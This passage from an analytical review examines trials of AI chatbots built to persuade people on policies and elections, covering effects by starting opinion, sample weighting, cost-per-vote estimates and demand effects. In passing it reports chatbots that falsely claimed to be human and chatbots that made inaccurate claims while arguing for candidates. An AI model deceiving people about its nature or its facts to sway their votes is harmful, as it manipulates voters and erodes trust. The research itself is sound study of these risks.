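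Results from chatbot trials are hard to reconcile with widespread backlash. Initial opponents moved towards the chatbot's position on average in the British trials, the American election trial and the Massachusetts ballot trial. The election trial is a demanding test because the candidates' names are themselves a group cue. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Rand argues that the results contradict theories of motivated reasoning because facts and evidence increased persuasion, particularly among people who opposed the chatbot's candidate. The trials contradict the claim that partisans ignore unwelcome evidence, but they can't show whether partisans give it less weight, because nobody knows how far the same people would have moved without partisan motives.

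### Effects on initial opponents

In the British trials, Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 15.2 points among participants who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position, compared with 9.4 among all participants. The effect on these opponents was about 1.6 times the average, and the ratio was the same for the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training. The other participants must have moved by an average of 3.6 points if half of the sample initially disagreed, or 5.5 points if 40% did.

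The American election trial also found larger changes among opponents, but accounts of it differ on one figure. The health news site The Doctor Will See You Now reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after talking to a pro-Harris chatbot, while likely Harris voters moved 1.51 points towards Trump after talking to a pro-Trump one. Gabriela Czarnek gave Science in Poland figures of 3.9 and 2.3, both for conversations about policy. The 1.51 may be an average that also includes conversations about the candidates' personal qualities, which were less persuasive. If so, 3.9 should be compared with 2.3, and the difference between the parties is smaller than the widely reported figures suggest.

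In their supplement, Lin and colleagues compare the randomly assigned groups, which is more reliable than these before-and-after changes. Their regression estimates how the gap between people who talked to the two chatbots varies with starting preference. The gap was 3.7 points among people one standard deviation more favourable to Trump than the average participant, and 2.1 points among those one standard deviation more favourable to Harris. The difference of 1.5 points has an interval from 0.1 to 3.0, so the effect probably varies with partisanship, but the variation may be very small. In Canada and Poland, the gap was also larger among supporters of the right-leaning candidate, but chance could easily produce differences of that size.

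The difference is no longer clear when the outcome is voting intention. The pro-Harris chatbot raised the share of participants who intended to vote for her by 2.1 percentage points, and the increase was about the same among likely Trump voters and likely Harris voters (the interval for the difference is −2.0 to 1.7 points). The pro-Trump chatbot raised the share for him by 1.4 points, again without a clear difference between the groups. Lin and colleagues suggest that the chatbots changed opponents' preferences but made existing supporters more likely to vote, so the similar effects could have different causes.

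### Why opponents may move further

The simplest explanation is that opponents have more room to move. A participant who starts at 95 can move at most 5 points towards full agreement. This limit is called a ceiling effect, or a floor effect at the bottom of the scale. In Canada, Carney supporters who had put their likelihood of voting at 100 ended 1.2 points lower after talking to a chatbot that argued for him, probably because their second answers could only stay the same or fall.

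Scales can also compress changes in opinion before people reach the end of the scale. Suppose a person's underlying opinion has no upper limit and the survey converts it to a score from 0 to 100 along an S-shaped (logistic) curve. An argument that moves one person from 50 to 62 would then move others from 20 to 29, from 80 to 87 and from 95 to 97. All four people responded equally to the argument, but their scores rose by 12, 9, 7 and 2 points. Coppock makes the same point about his hypothesis, noting that persuasion can be parallel in people's underlying opinions without being parallel in their survey answers.

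One way to adjust for the ceiling is to divide the movement by the distance to full agreement. Opponents who start at 25 on average and move 15 points cover a fifth of the 75 points available to them, and supporters who start at 80 and move 4 points also cover a fifth of their 20. By this measure the groups are equally responsive, even though one effect is almost four times the other. Choosing issues with moderate initial support also reduces the ceiling problem, and Hackenburg and colleagues did so for the ten issues in the first part of their British research.

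Room to move on the scale can't explain every difference. In the Massachusetts trial, strong opponents and strong supporters of legalising psychedelic drugs both had most of the scale available to move towards the chatbot's position, but opponents moved 14.8 points and supporters only 5.6. The difference is at the edge of statistical significance, with an interval from about 0 to 19 points. On a separate question about attitudes to legalising psychedelics, the effects were 17.2 and 5.1 points, a difference less likely to be due to chance.

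How firmly people hold their views probably matters too. Likely Trump voters and British opponents of a policy both had plenty of room to move, but the Trump voters moved 3.9 points and the British opponents 15.2. Americans had heard about Trump for years, whereas many British participants may have had no firm opinion on the policy they discussed. An extreme answer isn't necessarily a firm one, since someone can answer 0 on the legalisation of psychedelics after a few seconds' thought, and new information may then change that answer considerably.

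In the election trials, the chatbots also had different instructions for supporters and opponents. Each chatbot had to increase support for its candidate in both groups, but it encouraged supporters to vote and discouraged opponents from voting. Vargiu and Nai, who refereed the paper, pointed out in the peer review file that this could produce a mixed message. A chatbot might praise Trump to a Harris supporter while trying to persuade the same person not to vote. Any difference between the groups could therefore come partly from differences in what the chatbots wrote.

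### The direction asymmetry in the Yale trial

The second trial in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks* found a large difference in effect between arguments for liberal and conservative positions. In November 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le asked 6,157 Americans whether they agreed with a $15 minimum wage or with in-state tuition for undocumented immigrants, with no neutral option. Participants assigned to a chatbot then talked to one that argued against their answer, so opponents of each policy got the liberal arguments and supporters got the conservative ones. The effects below are shifts towards the chatbot's position in percentage points, pooled across both issues.

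| Model | Arguing for the policy (liberal position) | Arguing against it (conservative position) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 | 20.9 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 20.7 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | 16.9 | 7.9 |

On average, arguing for the policy shifted about 21% of participants and arguing against it shifted about 10%. Each figure comes from a valid experiment, because participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot or the control group. But which side they heard depended on their own opinions, so the difference between the two figures is not a randomized comparison. Opponents and supporters of the policies differ in many ways, any of which could affect how easily they are persuaded.

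Chen, Kalla and Le offer four possible explanations. The models may argue better for Democratic positions, people with conservative views may be easier to persuade, the conservatives on Prolific may be unusual, or the result may be specific to these two issues.

The models may argue more skillfully for one side than the other. Vargiu and Nai note that chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, in several countries and with several models. Rand reports that the chatbot for Trump was no more persuasive than the one for Harris, and if anything slightly less, with a similar pattern in Canada and Poland. The Polish vote results are less consistent. In the first round, Nawrocki's chatbot gained him 6.3 percentage points and Trzaskowski's gained him 9.5, but in a runoff the gains were 13.3 and 11.4. The election trials therefore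 leave open whether the models argue less well for the right. The Yale asymmetry appeared in models from four companies, with ratios between 1.8 and 2.2, so one company's training is unlikely to be the cause, although all four models could share a political lean.

If conservatives saw the chatbots as biased against them, they should have moved less, but they moved more. They may have held weaker opinions on these particular policies. The first question had no neutral option, so people without a view had to pick a side. If most of them chose to disagree with in-state tuition, the "opponents" would have included many people who were easy to persuade.

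Most of the asymmetry seems to have come from the tuition question, judging by the published standard errors. When Chen, Kalla and Le averaged the two directions for Claude, the standard error was 1.4 points on the minimum wage but 12.1 on tuition. Their method produces a larger standard error when the averaged results differ more, so the two directions must have differed much more on tuition. When two results have similar weights and differ greatly, each lies about one standard error from their average. The tuition average was 19.3 points, so Claude's effect was roughly 31 points when it argued for in-state tuition and 7 when it argued against it. A similar calculation from the averages in the table gives about 21 and 16 points for the minimum wage.

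The gap was 24 points on one issue and about 5 on the other, so a general advantage for liberal arguments is doubtful. To test for one, researchers would need many issues, including some on which conservatives want change and liberals defend the current policy. They could also randomly assign the direction of the argument among people near the middle of the scale, who have similar room to move either way. This would separate the effect of the argument's direction from differences between the people who hear it, but the result would apply only to people without strong views.

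### A chatbot built to reduce polarisation

Arguments for one side move both groups in the same direction, so they can't be expected to close the gap between them. A chatbot that gives each group different arguments might close it. Walter (2025) tested this at ZEW, a German economic research institute, in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*.

The first experiment, in December 2024, had 811 American participants and concerned support for Ukraine. Participants rated their position from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win), with 4 meaning support should stay at its current level. Walter excluded people who chose 4. The rest could talk for six minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. In the treated group, the chatbot tried to move participants towards 4, using one set of arguments for people who wanted more support and another for those who wanted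 less. In the control group, it discussed the same subject but tried to leave opinions unchanged.

The persuasive chatbot reduced the average distance from the midpoint by 0.39 scale units compared with the control group, or 6.5 points on a 0–100 scale (4.3 to 8.7). In the treated group, the gap between liberals and conservatives fell 15%, from 1.86 units to 1.58, while the control group's gap did not change. Most participants in both groups gave the same answer before and after. Participants who moved further from the middle were not significantly more common in the treated group, which is further evidence against backlash. Participants reported a better understanding of people who disagreed with them, but their feelings towards those people did not improve.

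The reduction in polarisation of 20 percentage points described in the abstract appears to be a relative reduction of 20%, since 0.39 is about a fifth of a typical starting distance of 2 units. Reading it as 20 points on a 0–100 scale would overstate the effect threefold.

Walter also reports that the chatbot worked equally well on liberals and conservatives, but the published regression doesn't test this. Its coefficient for political side compares how much liberals and conservatives changed across the treated and control groups combined. Testing whether the chatbot's effect differed between the sides requires an interaction term. In a separate analysis by starting opinion, people with stronger pro-Ukraine views were more likely to move towards the middle. The chatbot clearly made views more moderate on average, but it remains uncertain whether the size of its effect depended on party.

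The second experiment, in August 2025, compared how a chatbot, human persuaders and a written text affected opinions on whether to reduce immigration. Each human persuader could earn a $1 bonus for changing the other person's opinion. All three groups ended closer to the midpoint, though the shift in the human persuaders' group could be due to chance. The text produced the largest shift, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

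This experiment had no control group, which is a particular problem because Walter again excluded people who started at the midpoint. Some participants who usually answer 4 will have chosen 3 or 5 the first time and returned to 4 the second time. This regression to the mean would reduce the average distance even if no one had been persuaded. The three methods can still be compared, but the size of each method's effect is unknown.

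### How the mix of participants changes the average

When opponents and other participants respond differently, the average effect depends on how many of each take part. If p is the share of initial opponents in the sample, then

average effect = p × (effect on opponents) + (1 − p) × (effect on everyone else).

Suppose a chatbot moves opponents by 15 points and everyone else by 4, which is close to what the British trials imply if half the participants disagreed at first.

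| Sample | Calculation | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Half opponents | 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 4 | 9.5 points |
| 30% opponents | 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 4 | 7.3 points |
| Opponents only | 1 × 15 | 15 points |

The chatbot is equally persuasive in all three samples, but its average effect in the last is twice that in the second. The difference grows if the researchers report standardised effects, because answers vary less in a sample of opponents. The effect is 0.33 standard deviations in the evenly split sample, where the standard deviation is 29 points, and 1.03 in the sample of opponents, where it is 14.5 points. A reader who saw only the standardised figures could conclude that one chatbot was three times as persuasive as another, although the chatbots were identical.

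Published trials differ in how participants' starting opinions relate to the position being argued. The British trials averaged over people with all starting opinions, the conspiracy trial studied only believers, and the second Yale trial argued against every participant's view. A ranking of their headline results would therefore partly reflect differences between the samples.

Comparisons within a single paper can have the same problem. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks* tested Grok 4 in both of its trials and found an average shift of about 15 percentage points in August 2025 and 12 in November. In August, the model argued for in-state tuition and against a higher minimum wage, regardless of what participants already thought. In November, it argued both sides of each issue, always with people who disagreed with the side it was arguing. The 3-point fall is therefore weak evidence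 about whether the model became less persuasive.

The fairest comparison uses the same kind of participant in each trial. Suppose a new chatbot moves a sample of opponents by 12 points. It is less persuasive with opponents than the chatbot in the table, which moved them by 15 points, even though the older chatbot averaged only 9.5 points across an evenly split sample.

To predict the average effect in a particular population, researchers can weight each group's effect by its share of that population. If half of the British participants were opponents, the effects were 15.2 points for them and 3.6 for the rest, for an average of 9.4. In a population with 30% opponents, the expected average would be 0.3 × 15.2 + 0.7 × 3.6, or 7.1 points. This assumes that opponents in the new population are like those in the trial. Mild opponents could respond very differently from committed ones, so several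 bands of starting opinion are better than two if the trial is large enough to estimate an effect for each.

Both methods require separate results for opponents and other participants, but many papers publish only the average. If a paper also gives the share of opponents, readers can calculate a range for the effect on them. For example, if the average effect is 9.5 points and half of the sample was opposed, the effect on opponents is between 9.5 and 19 points. This assumes that opponents moved at least as far as everyone else and that the others did not, on average, move away from the chatbot's position.

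Trials also need to define opponents the same way. On a 0–100 scale, opponents might include everyone below 50, even people at 49 who hardly disagree. The Yale trial forced undecided people to choose a side, while Walter excluded them. Even with identical chatbots, a trial that counts more undecided people as opponents will probably show a larger shift in support, because those people need to move only slightly to change sides.

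## How the audience changes the estimate, from paid participants to the public

Weighting a trial by the share of initial opponents corrects one difference between its participants and the public, but others are harder to correct. Participants in chatbot trials have joined a survey company's panel, accepted a task for money and typed replies to a chatbot, which most voters would never do. A trial therefore estimates the effect of a conversation on people who are willing to have one. The effect on an electorate also depends on how many voters are willing and what they believe about the chatbot.

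### Who takes part

Lin and colleagues recruited 1,169 participants for the American election trial from Prolific and 1,137 from a similar company, CloudResearch Connect. The participants included 1,063 Democrats, 874 Republicans and 369 independents. Among supporters of either candidate, the median participant rated their likelihood of voting at 100 out of 100 before the conversation, so the trial provides little evidence about people who seldom vote.

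These participants also had to write answers to two open-ended questions before the conversation. Such questions screen out people who won't type a few sentences. Lin and colleagues count dropouts only among the 2,457 people who finished every question before the conversation, so their count omits anyone who quit earlier.

Of those 2,457 people, 6% left before the end, compared with 10% in Canada and 11% of everyone who started the study in Poland. Dropout did not detectably depend on which candidate's chatbot people talked to, so the comparison between chatbots is fair. But equal losses don't make the remaining participants typical, because someone who dislikes talking to machines would leave either group.

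The Yale trials included groups that only watched a video, so comparing dropout between groups shows how many people left because of the chatbot. In the first trial, 0.2% of the control group gave no final answers, compared with 0.8% of people whose chatbot presented itself as an AI and 2.3% of those whose chatbot claimed to be human. In the second, the chatbot groups lost 0.9% to 2.9%, and no video group lost more than 0.3%. These losses are too small to explain the results, since even if the roughly 1.5% of people missing from the first trial's chatbot groups had all ended at the bottom of the 1–5 scale, the effect of 0.363 would fall by at most 0.06. Five weeks later, about a third of participants did not return. Those who returned were about two years older on average than the original sample, and more often white.

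A referee warned Rand and his co-authors that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments, and that distraction and cynicism could weaken the chatbot's effect in a real campaign. Chen and colleagues found some support for this concern when they compared transcripts and concluded that people on Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than people who reached it through ads on Meta's platforms. It is harder to establish whether people who are willing to talk are also easier to persuade, because no trial can measure the effect of a conversation on people who refuse to have one.

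### Why Americans moved less than Canadians and Poles

The gap between people who talked to rival chatbots was about 3 points in the United States and about 10 in both Canada and Poland. Compared with the rival's chatbot, a candidate's own chatbot also raised the candidate's share of intended votes by 2 to 3 percentage points in the United States, 8 to 10 in Canada and 6 to 9 in the first round in Poland.

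Rand suggests that Americans had already heard a lot about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, so a few more facts added little. The Massachusetts ballot trial supports this explanation, because a single chatbot moved people without strong views by about 11 points. Americans are evidently not hard to persuade in general.

The trials differed in other ways, but none seems large enough to explain the difference in their results. Half of the American conversations were about the candidates' personal qualities, but even those about policy produced a gap of only 3.8 points. The Canadian and Polish trials took place the following year with different models, but newer models are unlikely to have tripled the effect, because models from different generations had nearly the same effect on the issue of in-state tuition.

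The chatbots' effects on voting intention grew when Poles had to choose between only two candidates, as Americans in effect do. A two-way choice therefore doesn't reduce the effect by itself, although decades of two-party competition may strengthen people's loyalties.

Three elections are too few to separate these explanations. How much a new audience already knows about the candidate or policy probably predicts the effect better than its nationality does.

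### What people believe about the chatbot

Labelling a chatbot as an AI makes little difference to how persuasive it is. In the first Yale trial, the effects of a chatbot that claimed to be human and one that identified itself as an AI differed by 0.00 on the 1–5 scale, with an interval of about ±1.6 points on a 0–100 scale. The difference was still negligible five weeks later. The comparison is imperfect because the chatbot that claimed to be human also claimed to be a teacher and wrote somewhat less. But results were similar in the conspiracy experiments, the trial on disclosure and research on labelled messages.

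Perceived political bias matters more. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that trade deficits shrink national wealth. A quarter of them first saw a blank screen, and another quarter read that AI models have biases that developers try to correct, with no mention of a political direction. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. For half of them, this warning also linked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party and showed him with one of its politicians, Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi. Each participant then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which argued for the economists' view.

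Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, or 30 points out of 100. It fell by 23 points after the shorter partisan warning and 21.5 after the longer one, which included a photograph. The longer warning therefore reduced the chatbot's effect by 8.5 points, with an interval of roughly 4 to 13. The share of people who completely abandoned the belief fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. Both partisan warnings also reduced persuasion compared with the general remark about bias, so the reduction came from the suggestion that the chatbot favoured the other side.

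DiGiuseppe and Robison estimate that the warning reduced the conversation's effect by 28% (16% to 40%), but the true percentage may be higher. Every participant started out agreeing with the mistaken belief, and the experiment had no group without persuasion, so some of the 30-point fall could be regression to the mean. If answers would have fallen by 5 points anyway, the warning reduced the effect from 25 points to 16.5, or by 34%. Regression to the mean doesn't affect the 8.5-point difference between the groups.

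The warnings did not make people lose interest. People who saw the longer warning wrote more and argued more with the chatbot, and they were no more dismissive of it. This fits the milder form of motivated reasoning. The warnings reduced persuasion somewhat more among Democrats than Republicans, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

These results concern economic questions on which experts largely agree, and a warning might have a different effect on opinions about a candidate. They still raise a problem for the election trials, because Lin and colleagues told their American participants that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and that the conversation's purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. According to the trial's supplement, they learned about the chatbot's instructions only afterwards, although Nature Asia (2025) reported that participants knew it would try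 to persuade them. A campaign's chatbot that names its candidate in the first message would not appear neutral, and in the disclosure trial, advance warning of the chatbot's aim and instructions halved its effect.

Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, similarly notes that the scientific setting of the Yale trials may have made the AI seem more neutral than it would elsewhere. Public attitudes may also change. Most people in DiGiuseppe and Robison's unwarned group had no strong view of ChatGPT's politics, but politicians in both parties have begun to accuse AI models of bias.

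### Reweighting to a new sample

When two samples differ in ways that the researchers measured, they can adjust the result from one to fit the other. Each participant gets a weight:

weight = how common such people are in the new sample / how common they are in the old one.

The analyst then takes weighted averages of the final answers in the treated and control groups and subtracts one from the other. Weighting by the share of opponents is the simplest case. When the weights account for more traits, such as age, ideology and several earlier opinions, a statistical model estimates them.

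*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* used this method to estimate the effect of a minimum-wage advertisement, which its August 2025 trial did not include. In the second Yale trial, five months earlier, an advertisement had shifted opinion against a $15 minimum wage by 9.7 percentage points. Participants in both trials had answered ten of the same questions beforehand. Adjusting the result to match the August participants lowered the estimate to 5.9 points. The chatbots in August had shifted opinion by 13.6 points, so the adjustment increased their lead over the advertisement from 3.9 points to 7.7.

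A fall that large requires a big change in the audience. Suppose the advertisement moves some people by 15 points and everyone else by 3. If the more responsive group makes up 56% of the old sample, the average effect is 0.56 × 15 + 0.44 × 3, or 9.7 points. For the average to fall to 5.9, that group's share would have to drop to 24%. Chen, Kalla and Le describe the differences between the two samples as small. Small differences on ten traits can add up, but they are unlikely to produce a fall this large unless the advertisement's effect varied greatly from person to person.

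The standard error also fell, from 1.6 points to 0.8. Weighting usually makes an estimate less precise, because a few people count for much more than the rest, so the adjustment may have changed more than the mix of participants. The effect is best read as a range, from the adjusted 5.9 points to the unadjusted 9.7.

Reweighting also can't account for kinds of people who are missing from the sample, because it only changes how much each participant counts. Everyone who completes a chatbot trial was willing to talk to a chatbot, so no set of weights can make the sample represent people who would have ignored it.

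### Receiving and accepting a message

Chen and colleagues deal with those absent people by dividing persuasion into two steps, which they take from the political scientist John Zaller's 1992 book on public opinion. A person must first receive a message and can then accept or reject it. If the message has no effect on people who don't receive it, then

effect on everyone targeted = share who receive the message × effect on those who receive it.

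A survey experiment sets the first term close to 1. In the second Yale trial, participants were told to pay attention and had to stay on the page with the video or chatbot for at least 30 seconds. In a campaign, the first term can be tiny. When Chen and colleagues advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms without offering payment, the advertisements reached 14,523 accounts and led to 650 clicks, but only 55 people, or 0.4% of the accounts, wrote anything to the chatbot. Even if the conversation moved those people by 5 points, the average effect on everyone who saw the advertisement would be 0.02 points.

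Money can make up for a low response, because a campaign can keep buying advertisements until enough people reply. Chen and colleagues therefore compare costs:

cost per vote = cost of reaching one person / effect on that person.

### The Yale cost calculation, line by line

The calculation compares an unskippable YouTube video ad with three ways of recruiting people to talk to a chatbot. Each column starts with the money spent and ends with the cost per vote.

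| | YouTube advertisement | Chatbot, unpaid, through Meta | Chatbot, $1 reward, through Meta | Chatbot, through Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $50 per 1,000 views | $199.74 | $96.35, plus $168 in gift cards | Participant payment and fees |
| Conversations with at least one message from the user | None | 55 | 102 | Every participant |
| Cost per view or conversation | $0.05 | $3.68 | $2.64 | $2.39 |
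| Effect in the survey after five weeks | 5 points | 5 points | 5 points | 5 points |
| Share of that effect assumed to survive | 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cost per vote | $100 | $74 | $53 | $48 |

The cost of each conversation includes about 5 cents for running the model. For the unpaid campaign, $199.74 divided by 55 is $3.63, or $3.68 with the 5 cents added. Dividing $3.68 by 0.05, the 5-point effect as a proportion, gives $74. For YouTube, 1% of 5 points is 0.05 points, or 0.0005 as a proportion, and $0.05 divided by 0.0005 is $100. Hedrih reports that the paper has since appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, with a range of $48 to $75 for chatbots.

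Chatbots therefore look cheaper per vote, but Chen and colleagues stress that they are harder to use at scale. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and talking to all of them would yield 5,500 votes. YouTube estimated that a month of advertising would reach 42 million people, and even an effect of 0.05 percentage points per person would yield 21,000 votes. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement with the $1 reward, and 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing it to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. The true number would probably be lower, because people respond better to a university than to most other advertisers.

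### Testing the assumptions

The ranking depends mainly on the deflator, the fraction of a survey effect assumed to remain in ordinary life. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the video's effect would remain if it ran as a YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. They used the lowest answer, 1%, for the advertisement, partly because campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. They did not deflate the chatbot's effect.

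The next table applies the same deflator to both. All the figures use the 5-point effect and the costs above.

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Advertisement | Chatbot through Prolific | Chatbot through unpaid Meta advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,780 | $7,360 |
| 14% | $7 | $341 | $526 |
| 60% | $1.70 | $80 | $123 |
| 100% | $1 | $48 | $74 |

If the same deflator applies to both, the chatbot on Prolific costs about 48 times as much per vote as the advertisement, whatever the deflator's value. This is because the two have the same effect in the survey, but a conversation costs $2.39 and a view costs 5 cents. Even if the chatbot kept its full effect, it would be cheaper only if the advertisement kept less than about 2% of its own. If the advertisement keeps 14%, the median expert's figure, it costs $7 per vote, compared with $48 for the chatbot at full effect.

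Using the same deflator for the chatbot and the advertisement may understate the chatbot's relative effect. A YouTube viewer can look away until the advertisement ends, but someone who has typed a reply must have given the conversation at least some attention. But the people who came through Meta were much less attentive than survey participants. Even with the $1 reward, the user wrote nothing in 59% of conversations, while the median participant in the Yale surveys wrote four messages. The calculation also counts a single message as a full conversation. Counting only people who wrote at least twice raises the cost per vote in the paid campaign from $53 to $73. The chatbot's deflator is probably higher than the advertisement's, but nothing suggests that it is close to 100%.

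The price of advertising matters almost as much. According to data from Google, 1,000 views cost $2.70 to $8.10, while campaign professionals said $50 was typical in the 2024 election. At Google's prices, the advertisement costs $5 to $16 per vote even with the 1% deflator. The chatbot therefore has an advantage only under both the highest advertising price and the lowest expert estimate.

Two smaller problems concern the survey effect. The experts estimated what would remain one day after viewing, but Chen and colleagues applied the deflator to the effect after five weeks, which had already faded. This counts the first day's fading twice and somewhat overstates the advertisement's cost. The 5-point effect is also close to the average across three immigration questions. For in-state tuition alone, the appendix gives 7 points for both the chatbot and the video. Using 7 would lower every cost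 by 29% without changing the ranking.

Chance adds further uncertainty because the campaign produced only 55 conversations. Another unpaid campaign of the same size could easily have produced as few as 41 or as many as 72, which would put the cost per vote between about $57 and $97.

The word "vote" is the most misleading part of the calculation. On the most favourable assumptions, $48 is the cost of one more person who agrees with a policy five weeks later. The 5 points are a change in the share of people who support an immigration policy in a survey, and people can change their view of college tuition without changing their vote. Campaign contact late in a general election moves votes by about 0.13 percentage points, with an interval that includes zero. If a chatbot conversation had the same effect, a vote would cost about $1,800 on Prolific.

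### Chatbots in the 2026 campaigns

American campaigns began using chatbots to text voters before the 2026 midterm elections, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. The chatbot draws its answers from the speeches, press releases and website that the campaign supplies. Marty Santalucia of the Democratic firm Vector Political said his company had sent over 3 million texts, which led to more than 35,000 conversations, a rate of about 1.2%. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people, or 1.7%, had a conversation with his chatbot.

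These rates are close to those on Meta, even though texts reach people directly. If each of 35,000 conversations had the five-week effect from the Yale survey, together they would win about 1,750 supporters for a policy. Applying the median expert's deflator reduces that to about 245. The cost per supporter is unknown because CBS News gives no prices.

Santalucia also said that 10% to 20% of people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour. If so, 3,500 to 7,000 people had conversations several times as long as any in the trials. An hour-long conversation might persuade people more than a nine-minute one, but people who talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long are probably unusual, and many may have supported its candidate already.

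These figures measure engagement rather than persuasion, and they include no control group. Another company, Convos.ai, uses the conversation to score each voter from 0 to 100 on how strongly they support the candidate. Campaigns can use the score to decide whom to contact again, but it doesn't show whether the conversation changed anyone's mind. The Yale researchers ran their Meta campaigns in ordinary life, but they too recorded only who talked to the chatbot, not what those people thought afterwards.

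A field experiment could measure that, but randomizing whom to text would be impractical because so few people reply. If 1.7% of recipients replied, a 5-point effect on them would average less than 0.1 points across all recipients, and detecting it would take millions of voters. The canvassing experiments avoided this problem by comparing only people who answered the door. A texting campaign could likewise compare only people who reply, if it randomly assigned the chatbot's topic after the first reply.

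Many voters consult chatbots without being recruited for a study. In a September 2026 survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, about one in five voters said they use chatbots for election news and voting, with similar rates among Democrats and Republicans. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a man in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. It replied that it shouldn't manipulate his views or tell him how to vote, but offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose.

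A campaign spends nothing on the receiving step for these voters, and the chatbot probably seems more neutral to them than one that texts on a candidate's behalf. But the trials' effects don't carry over to these voters, because the researchers instructed the chatbots to persuade and chose which side to argue. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might instead select information that reinforces a voter's existing leaning. That could leave average opinion unchanged while making people on both sides more certain.

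Several voters told NPR that they use chatbots mainly for local and other lesser-known races with little news coverage. Voters know least about those candidates, so a chatbot with a consistent slant could move them further in these races than in a presidential race.

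## Whether the change is real, lasts and leads to action

Most chatbot trials record people's answers minutes after a conversation. Those answers matter outside the trial, such as in an election, only if people mean them, still hold the same views weeks later and act on them.

### Answering to please the researcher

People in experiments sometimes guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. Researchers call the resulting bias a demand effect. Orne described this problem in psychology laboratories in 1962.

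Chatbot trials look especially vulnerable to demand effects, in which participants give the answer they think the researchers want. People who have just read nine minutes of arguments for a policy know which answer would count as a success, but a control group that chatted about recycling doesn't. Subtracting the control group's mean can't remove this effect, because it removes only influences that act on both groups. The election trials compared chatbots that argued for opposing sides, so participants eager to please would have moved in opposite directions, and the difference between the groups would include the demand effect twice.

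To measure the problem, Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them the hypothesis. The experiments covered such subjects as a white supremacist rally and an attack on a country developing nuclear weapons. The quantity of interest was

demand effect = treatment effect among people told the hypothesis − treatment effect among people not told.

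On average, this difference was indistinguishable from zero. Some participants were also told that they would earn 25 cents if their answers supported the hypothesis. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, this offer raised the effect by 14 percentage points in the experiment on nuclear weapons and by about 5 points in one on welfare. The offer made no detectable difference in samples from the survey company Qualtrics. Evidently some people can produce a demand effect when they are paid to, but they don't seem to do so otherwise.

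Mummolo and Peterson also looked at people who had correctly guessed the purpose of an earlier experiment in the same survey. The next experiment's effect was 6 points larger among them, with a standard error of 4. They made up 38% of the sample, so they would have inflated the average effect by 0.38 × 6, or about 2 points. In a chatbot trial nearly everyone might guess the purpose, and the same estimate would then imply an inflation of about 6 points. But the 6-point difference could easily be due to chance, and it falls to 1 point in a larger sample that includes people who had been told the hypothesis.

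A blog post, *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), discusses the researcher Gaurav Sood's suspicion that demand effects failed to appear because participants weren't attentive enough to produce them. Mummolo and Peterson did find some inattention. A third of participants could pick out the hypothesis from a list without being told it, and telling them raised that share by only 10 to 22 percentage points in the first two surveys. Chatbot participants pay closer attention, so inattention protects chatbot trials less against demand effects. In the disclosure trial reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 97.8% of people who saw only the AI label remembered it afterwards.

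De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) deliberately changed participants' beliefs about the researcher's aims in 11 standard economics tasks (*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*). The resulting bounds on demand effects averaged 0.13 standard deviations, or about 3.5 points on a typical 0–100 opinion scale. The tasks included games with real money, in which participants could lose money by trying to please the researcher. People lose no money by changing their answers in an opinion survey, so the bias there could be larger.

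A bias of 3 or 4 points would still leave most of the 9.4-point and 13.9-point effects in the British policy trials. It would be larger than the effect in the American election trial, which was 1.4 points per chatbot. But demand effects can't have added that much to the American result unless the chatbots' arguments moved people in the opposite direction, and there is little other evidence that they did.

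The disclosure trial provides the most direct evidence from a chatbot. Participants who learned the chatbot's aim and instructions moved 6.8 points less than those who did not (4.4 to 9.2), argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. If participants were trying to be helpful, those who knew the aim should have moved more. But the aim was a campaign's, and someone can resist a campaign while still wanting to help a researcher. The result is strong evidence that people don't simply defer to a chatbot, and weaker evidence that they don't defer to whoever runs the survey.

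### Remedies for demand effects

*How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects*, a review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with such effects. One safeguard is a control group that talks to a chatbot about something neutral, which Hackenburg and colleagues used in their trial comparing AI with expert human persuaders. Any goodwill from a pleasant chat then affects both groups equally, but participants in the persuasive conversations still know which answer their partner wants.

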